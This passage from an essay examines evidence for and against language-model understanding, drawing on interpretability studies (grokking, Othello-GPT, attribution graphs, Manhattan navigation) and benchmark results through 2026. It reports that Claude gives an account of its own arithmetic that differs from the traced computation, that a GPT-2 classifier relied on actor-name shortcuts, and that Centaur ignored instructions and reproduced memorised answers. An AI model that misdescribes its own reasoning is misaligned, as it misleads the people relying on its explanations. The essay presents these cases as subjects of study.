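Nanda and colleagues tested this account against the network. In step 2, a single sine or cosine of a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variation in each quantity they examined. When they replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

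Nanda and colleagues also followed the network through training. It first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular method alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss, removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only during this last stage. Without such a penalty, the network didn't grok.

So a regression can start as something like LOOK-UP and end as something like EQUATION while training on the same examples throughout. This is the clearest known case in which fitting examples produced a general procedure, but the conditions were especially favourable: the target has one simple, exact rule, and weight decay pushed the network towards it. Freeborn trained a similar network and saw the same jump, but he points out that nothing suggests the network has a general grasp of arithmetic; for example,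 it can't add modulo 114.

### Other methods for the same sum

Later research found that networks don't all do modular addition in the same way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) review these results in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. With different training settings, some networks use a "pizza" method, which averages the two numbers' positions on the circle, instead of the "clock" method, which adds their angles. On a clock face, 9 and 5 have the same sum as 8 and 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 7. Some networks contain both methods.

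McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each hidden unit responds to a set of possible answers, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. The sets are only approximate, since a prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, which matches their experiments. Whether the clock and the pizza are then the same algorithm depends on how detailed a description we want.

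A network trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Multiplication had seemed to need a much less tidy method, spread across all the frequencies, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the network in the wrong variables. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁷. This is the same as 3¹, or 3, which is also the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. So a network can look like a tangle of special cases when it is computing a simple rule that nobody has looked for.

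The circular method also appears in models that don't process tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on pictures of sums groks too, and combines periodic features using the same trigonometric identities.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players place discs to trap lines of the opponent's discs between their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so you can't tell a disc's current colour just from who placed it.

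In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or any pictures of the board. For one version, they left out every game that started with a particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. Beckmann and Queloz recount that this version still predicted legal moves in the omitted games, so it wasn't recalling games from training.

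Li's team then looked for the board in the activations. Linear probes did poorly, but probes that were small neural networks identified the contents of squares with error rates as low as 1.7%. Freeborn notes that similar probes failed on an untrained network, so the success depended on what the model had learned. The comparison matters because a complicated probe might work out the board from the moves by itself, even if the model hasn't.

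The intervention test was more important. The researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They left the list of moves unchanged, but the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which is hard to explain if the model relied only on which moves tend to follow one another.

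Another team, which also included Nanda, soon found why the linear probes had failed. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t = 1, so no weighted sum of m and t can separate black discs from white ones. But a linear probe for m worked almost perfectly.

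The model's predictions depend on an internal board, but it seems to maintain that board partly through many special-case rules. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found rules that update particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. They also found units that track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common at that stage, such as moves to the edge late in the game. Nanda's team had already found that the model relies less on its board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules are enough by then.

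Beckmann and Queloz report that larger and more recent language models develop very similar internal representations of the board when trained on Othello. But Othello has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and the moves determine the board completely, while text gives a much less complete description of the world.

### Addition and line breaks in large models

In a large model, almost every unit responds to a mixture of unrelated things, because the model represents many more features than it has units. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the model's computation with replacement units, only a few of which are active at a time. These are easier to label. The researchers then calculate how much each active replacement unit contributes to later ones and to the output, and draw this as an attribution graph. They start with millions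 of connections and keep those that account for most of the computation. The graph is an approximation, and whatever the replacement units fail to reproduce goes into "error" terms that nobody can interpret.

Anthropic used this method in 2025 to trace how a version of Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. As Queloz and Beckmann describe it, one pathway estimates the sum as about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

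When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the computation that the researchers traced. Claude's explanation may come from its training text, which contains many explanations of the school method. We can't treat a model's account of its own reasoning as a record of what it did, but an inaccurate account doesn't show that the model guessed the answer.

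Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses the same 28 units in one layer for plain sums and for addition questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model treats "What month is eight months after June?" as 8 + 6, and later layers convert the sum, 14, to February. It adds the numbers on circles with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 share a position on the circle with 5 positions, but the circle with 20 positions separates them. The researchers had expected the model to add months on a circle with 12 positions, which would wrap around automatically.

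Anthropic's study of line breaks, mentioned earlier for its helix-like curves, found another use of rotation. Suppose a text's lines are at most 60 characters wide and the current line already has 55. A six-letter word won't fit, so the next token should be a line break. To predict this, a model has to compare the current line's length with the maximum width, although its input is tokens rather than characters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention makes this comparison by rotating the representation of the character count relative to that of the line width.

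These tasks are easy to check because we know in advance which quantities matter. Anthropic also traced how Claude answered a medical question about a woman 30 weeks pregnant who has abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. The attribution graph ran through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, although the prompt hadn't named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's top suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of a rival diagnosis that was also active in the model. This is good evidence that the answer depended on a diagnosis and not just on words that often occur together, but one prompt doesn't show how often the model works this way.

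### Several routes to the same answer

Even a careful intervention can miss a mechanism. Certain attention heads in GPT-2 help it complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" by copying "Mary" into the prediction. If researchers suppress one of these heads, backup heads in later layers copy the name instead. The output may hardly change, even though the suppressed head was copying the name before.

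*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) looked for such alternatives by searching GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could perform a task by itself, penalising each new search for reusing connections from earlier circuits. It found several circuits with little overlap. Three connections seemed to be common to all of them, but the search could still find a working circuit when any one of the three was excluded.

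The mechanisms in a model can also give conflicting answers. Queloz and Beckmann cite research that found a circuit that correctly judges whether a syllogism's conclusion follows. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can override this circuit, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Rai and colleagues (2025) raised a model's accuracy at matching parentheses from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening reliable mechanisms that it already had but that worse ones had outweighed.

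A network can also reach good answers by a bad method. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who appeared mostly in one kind of review. Replacing such a name with one from the other kind of review often reversed the model's classification.

Researchers can separate general mechanisms from narrow ones by checking how many inputs depend on each part of a model. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who removed the parts whose parameters had little effect on the average loss. The models then reproduced much less text word for word and did worse at answering questions from memory, but their logical reasoning was largely intact.

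### Tiers, fractures and polyphony

Philosophers have proposed three ways to describe this mixture. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) arrange the mechanisms in tiers of understanding. A feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge gives a model conceptual understanding, because it connects many descriptions of the same thing. Links between features store facts, and an internal representation of a board tracks facts that change, which they call understanding of the state of the world. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which one procedure replaces many memorised cases, as in modular addition. A model can reach different tiers on different tasks and combine mechanisms from several tiers, which they think limits how far we can trust it.

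Freeborn argues that networks often have real understanding by his definition, but that it is usually fractured. His standard is an ideal of science in which a few principles explain many cases. He contrasts this with what the philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a "monstrous" theory, whose parts don't support one another. The modular-addition network resembles such a theory before grokking, because its correct answer to 55 + 71 is no evidence that it will get 56 + 71 right. After grokking, it computes both answers with the same procedure.

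Freeborn thinks fractures are common because of how training works. Large networks can fit the same data with a patchwork of local rules or with a single general one. Gradient descent often reaches a patchwork first, and once the loss is low, there is little pressure to replace it. In networks trained on modular addition, weight decay supplied that pressure. Freeborn also expects networks to use internal variables that don't match the natural ones in a subject. He discusses language models only briefly and leaves a full account for later work.

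In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) object that "fractured" suggests a unity that has been lost. They prefer "polyphonic", a word for music with several independent voices. They compare a model to a jury that works in relays. Each day a new panel reads the notes on the table, adds its own and leaves. The panels vary in ability, nobody is in charge, and the last panel has to deliver a single verdict. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. The circuitry doesn't have to be the same each time. They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably the model uses that circuitry.

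Interpretations differ most clearly on addition. Freeborn cites research that found language models use a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic. Freeborn takes this as a sign of partial understanding, because the heuristics capture real patterns that don't fully generalise. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a crude heuristic can be part of a sound method. For 36 + 59, a rough estimate of the sum and its last digit together give the exact answer, though neither is enough alone.

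If the model's estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number with the right last digit is always the correct sum. If the estimate is off by 8, that number is off by 10. The method may therefore fail for larger numbers, if the estimates become less accurate. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about whether a model that adds well over a limited range, without a single principle that covers all numbers, has a defective understanding of addition or a different kind.

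### How a sceptic reads the same findings

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that the models understand anything. Any system that predicts complicated data well has to compute quantities that correlate with whatever produced the data. Beckmann and Queloz consider a climate model, which may have no variable for jet streams. A suitable classifier could still find jet streams in the model's activity, but we wouldn't say that the model understands them.

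They reply that Othello-GPT's board is easier to read than the information in the climate example, since linear probes can recover it, and that the model's predictions depend on it. They also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, roughly matching the board's grid, though they haven't shown that the model uses this layout. The intervention test, which supports the claim about predictions, is the best part of the reply because the climate example is only about finding information. But an ordinary Othello program also stores the board and uses it to choose legal moves, and few people would say that the program understands Othello. A sceptic can therefore agree that Othello-GPT has a working representation of the board but deny that this is enough for understanding.

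The sceptic can also question how far the findings generalise. Researchers have had most success where they already knew what to look for, such as the state of a board or the rules of addition. In large models, researchers label the features themselves and usually trace one prompt at a time. Queloz and Beckmann treat results from smaller models as proof of what transformers can do, but admit that nobody can yet fully reverse-engineer the largest ones.

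The evidence counts against the sceptical claim that models only copy or average the continuations of similar texts. Copying or averaging can't explain the modular-addition network's success on new pairs, or give us reason to expect that editing an internal board will change the model's moves. The evidence is much weaker against Searle's and Bender's objections, which allow for very sophisticated processing of symbols. The modular-addition network received 113 arbitrary tokens that we interpret as numbers, but its parameters would work just as well if the tokens stood for positions on a dial.

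## What do successes and failures on new problems show?

A model that has learned only surface patterns should fail when a problem changes in a way that breaks those patterns. Researchers have built many tests on this idea, and models from 2024 and 2025 failed many of them. In 2026, newer models did very well on some much harder problems. But a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, and it can succeed by a method that works only on that kind of test.

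### The inference from failure

Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor had concluded that she understood arithmetic. He now has to consider that she cheated, or that he reused questions and she memorised the answers. Applied to a model, the same reasoning has three steps:

1. If the model has some capacity, it should succeed on every kind of task that needs only that capacity.
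2. It fails on one of those tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere.

How much less confident depends on the test. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a model has the capacity and that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the capacity, given that it passes, is

P(pass | capacity) / [P(pass | capacity) + P(pass | no capacity)]

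Replacing "pass" with "fail" gives the probability after a failure. Here are three invented tests.

| test | chance of passing with the capacity | chance of passing without it | probability of capacity after a pass | after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| has an unrelated obstacle | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| allows a shortcut | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

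A failure on the fair test is nearly decisive. A failure means much less if the test contains an unrelated difficulty that makes capable systems fail too, and a pass means little if a shortcut is available. Most disputes about real tests are about whether a test is closer to the fair one, one with an unrelated difficulty, or one with a shortcut.

### Competence without performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, a system's underlying ability, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A nervous student can fail an exam in a subject she knows well. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers apply this distinction to models in only one direction, warning that a good score may not reflect real ability but rarely considering that a model may have the ability despite a bad score.

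Language models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three token numbers instead of ten letters. To answer correctly, it must have learned from text that the first token contains one r, the second none and the third two. They compare this to a limitation of perception. The failure is reasonable evidence that the model knows little about spelling, but poor evidence that it can't count to three.

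The way researchers test a model can also hide what it is able to do. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank, who tested whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences than when they asked which sentence was better. Answering the question takes an extra skill, judging sentences on request. In another study, people beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' input, the models did as well as people or better.

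Some models fail at a problem because they have too little computation, and can solve it when given more. One experimental model can repeat its internal computation as many times as its users choose. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks, in which the writer "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model ranked "jars" higher, and after more it ranked "glow sticks", the correct answer, higher. A model can also fail because a second mechanism interferes with a good one. The modular-addition network, for example, had already built a general method while its memorised answers were still causing errors on new problems.

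With enough excuses like these, we could explain away any failure by any model. An excuse is convincing only if the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed, as happened in the studies by Hu and Frank and by Lampinen.

Researchers sometimes disagree about why a model fails on a new problem. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes puzzles that Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave to GPT models. If abcd changes to abce, then qrst should change to qrsu. But if b and u swap places in the alphabet, the answer is qrsb. People still did well with altered alphabets, while the models got worse. Mitchell took this as evidence against understanding, because she considers doing the right thing in a new situation "the core of what understanding actually means". Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles require counting positions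 in the alphabet, and that the models counted badly without a program to help. People have to keep count too, but Millière and Rathkopf suggest that this is easier for someone who can look back at the alphabet. So the models couldn't do the whole task reliably, but this alone doesn't show that they lacked a grasp of analogy.

### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "north-east". They trained some models on shortest routes and others on random walks. On new pairs of places, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were possible. One model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

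A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence than it seems. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

The researchers also used a stricter test, which checked whether a model allowed the same onward routes after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The researchers then drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, the resulting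 map was much closer to the real one.

They then forced the models to make random detours and counted how many routes were still possible.

| chance of a detour at each move | shortest-route model | random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the model was in effect reconstructing its map at every turn. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and found that the model does contain an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's recorded position to a different intersection next to its destination. The model then chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

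The model makes mistakes because its representations of different intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one gets weaker on long, unusual routes. It may then produce a move that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. The test routes typically connected places 32 moves apart, while the training routes started about nine moves from their goal. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a harder detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

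So an incoherent map drawn from a model's answers doesn't prove that its internal map is incoherent. But Vafa's conclusion still holds for the models trained on shortest routes. These models had the worst maps, even though they were the best at finding short routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections in them to the same standard.

Later models still fail on some detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) introduced a narrower design for the same task and a training method that also makes the model predict its own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, transformers with the narrower design completed about 78% of the detour routes. A driver with a good map who always knew where she was would complete them all. If understanding requires both a good representation and the ability to use it,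 the random-walk model only partly understands Manhattan.

### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers infer from a few exam questions whether a student understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) why this works for people. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of those misunderstandings.

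In the formal version, an interpretation of a concept labels each possible use of it as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that people can all answer correctly only if their interpretation is f*. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if its interpretation agrees with f* on the keystone but differs elsewhere. If models can be wrong in ways that people never are, passing a human exam doesn't show that they understand the subject.

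The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They also misclassified about 27% of examples, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

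In a further test, each model produced an example and later judged whether it was valid. On a scale from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1 (random), GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. But when the models graded their own answers to questions they had written, o3-mini had a higher failure rate (0.66) than GPT-4o (0.46) or Claude 3.5 (0.36). So the low scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 don't establish that newer models were overcoming the problem. The two tests can't both be simple measures of how coherent a model's concepts are.

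There is also no human error rate to compare with these figures. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they say no one who understood the concept would make, and some are convincing. Other tasks are less clear-cut. In one, models judged whether Reddit posts showed particular psychological biases, with experts' labels as the right answers. A person who could define the sunk cost fallacy might still disagree with the experts about a post. The study shows that a correct definition was poor evidence of other abilities in the models tested. None of those models is current, so the study can't show whether the models of 2026 have the same weakness.

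### Puzzles that get longer

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. The number of moves therefore roughly doubles with each disk, and n disks take

2ⁿ − 1

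moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but models began to fail at about eight. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond some size. Near that point the models wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method made little difference.

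In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) attributed the failures to the tests. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers had counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short. When he asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones.

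A model that has learned the method could also fail because of occasional slips. If it gets each move right with probability 0.999, it completes 31 moves without error 97% of the time, 255 moves 77% of the time and 1,023 moves 36% of the time. Few people could write out 1,023 moves by hand without a mistake, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle.

These replies don't explain all the failures. Lawsen estimates that a solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000, and he accepts that accuracy collapses earlier than the limit requires. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, which we wouldn't expect if it slipped at a constant rate. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few examples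 of that puzzle. But the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it may take little more than memory. Lawsen also ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

These models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, carried out long procedures unreliably and did better on familiar puzzles. The results don't support the conclusion that reasoning models have a permanent limit.

### Choosing answer A

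Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama model that researchers trained further on data from psychology experiments. They reported in *Nature* in July 2025 that it reproduced human responses in 160 tasks. In a separate test, it predicted people's choices in modified experiments that were not in its training data. Some took this as a step towards a general theory of the mind.

According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, researchers at Zhejiang University tested Centaur by replacing the description of each task with the instruction "Please choose answer A". A model that followed the instruction would have chosen A every time, but Centaur kept giving the answers recorded in the original data. The researchers concluded that it had overfitted.

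This is a good test because it removes the information Centaur would need to solve the tasks as people do. Its answers must have depended on something else, so their match with human answers is weak evidence about how people think. But Centaur's training rewarded only predicting recorded choices, which may have weakened its ability to follow instructions. The result doesn't show that the original Llama, or a newer general model, would fail to choose A.

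### The results of 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

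The two scores aren't strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if Tier 4 had errors at that rate and every one made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored 58% on the old set, so most of the increase must come from better models.

ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a player can work out the rules of small interactive environments by trying things. The environments are like simple video games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard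 harness, the program that connects a model to the environments.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model receives. We could say that the standard harness kept the model from using an ability it already had, as a lack of paper can hold back a student, or that the model and the harness together have an ability that the model alone lacks. The two scores fit both descriptions, so it matters whether we are asking about the model or the whole system.

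New theorems, unlike benchmark problems, have no answers known in advance. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, two famous subjects in mathematics. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. By 7 October, mathematicians had had one day to read the manuscripts.

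A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. If a theorem begins "for every number that is both even and odd", Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because there are no such numbers. Mathematicians also have to judge whether the results are new and interesting. We can't work out how often the model succeeds from the number of manuscripts unless we also know how many problems it tried.

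### What a right answer rules out

If a problem and its solution were not in the training data, the model can't have retrieved the answer from storage. Companies rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to be sure of this for ordinary benchmarks. It is also unclear how different a problem has to be to count as new. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that changing the names in a story about false beliefs is hardly enough. A correct proof of a previously unproved theorem is the best case, since there was no answer to store. One can still call such a proof an interpolation between existing proofs, in the loose sense that the network combines features it has learned, but interpolation in that sense is not much of a limitation.

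A right answer to a new problem can still come from a shortcut. When straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, they divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Someone who guesses that the number always doubles gets all five right, but with six points the answer is 31. Final answers to the first five cases don't distinguish this person from someone who derived the correct formula, but asking for a proof would.

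Success also doesn't show which method a system used. It might find a proof by generating huge numbers of candidates and keeping whichever one Lean accepts. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method just because people don't use it, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism". In their view, a model that has learned an unusual but general way to add is competent at addition, while one that relies on a table of memorised sums isn't. So we should ask how widely the method works beyond the test. The orbit transformer, for example, predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly but failed when it had to predict forces.

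We also can't infer success on easy problems from success on hard ones. In February 2026, only months before Astra's results, ChatGPT gave nine wrong lists of the fighters in *The Hedge Knight*. These were different models, but people have often found such unevenness within one model. How much these failures matter depends on how broadly we define the capacity. The wrong lists are no evidence that a model doesn't understand algebra, but they count against a general ability to answer questions that any attentive reader could.

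Someone who adds the experience requirement or the history requirement can accept all 722 proofs and still deny that the model understands mathematics. But on an ability-based account, being able to reliably prove new theorems would be a large part of understanding mathematics, whatever the method.

### The same standard for people

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller language models often made the same mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash. The surgeon says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!", and the traditional solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave that answer even when the riddle stated that the surgeon was a man. Some critics took this as proof that the models couldn't reason, but nobody concludes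 from the Moses question that people can't reason.

People also often judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which can't be right. If 5% of a town's residents are bank clerks, at most 5% can be bank clerks who play chess. Psychologists conclude that people sometimes rely on a rough rule, not that they have no grasp of probability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair to excuse human errors as lapses while counting a model's errors against its competence. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise warn against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet.

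We can judge models and people by the same standard without excusing every error. When someone tells us that Noah built the Ark, we see our mistake at once and can answer similar questions correctly. We can check whether a model does the same. If it repeats its answer after a clear correction, the error is less likely to be a mere lapse. Models can also make mistakes that no person would, so the same exam results justify less trust in a model than in a doctor until we have tested the model more widely.

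The comparison also has to give people and models the same questions. We know that people can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, so an unreasonable standard can't explain the score of 0.50% in March 2026. For the same reason, the rise to 62.7% by September is better evidence of a new ability than a higher score on a test with an unknown human error rate.
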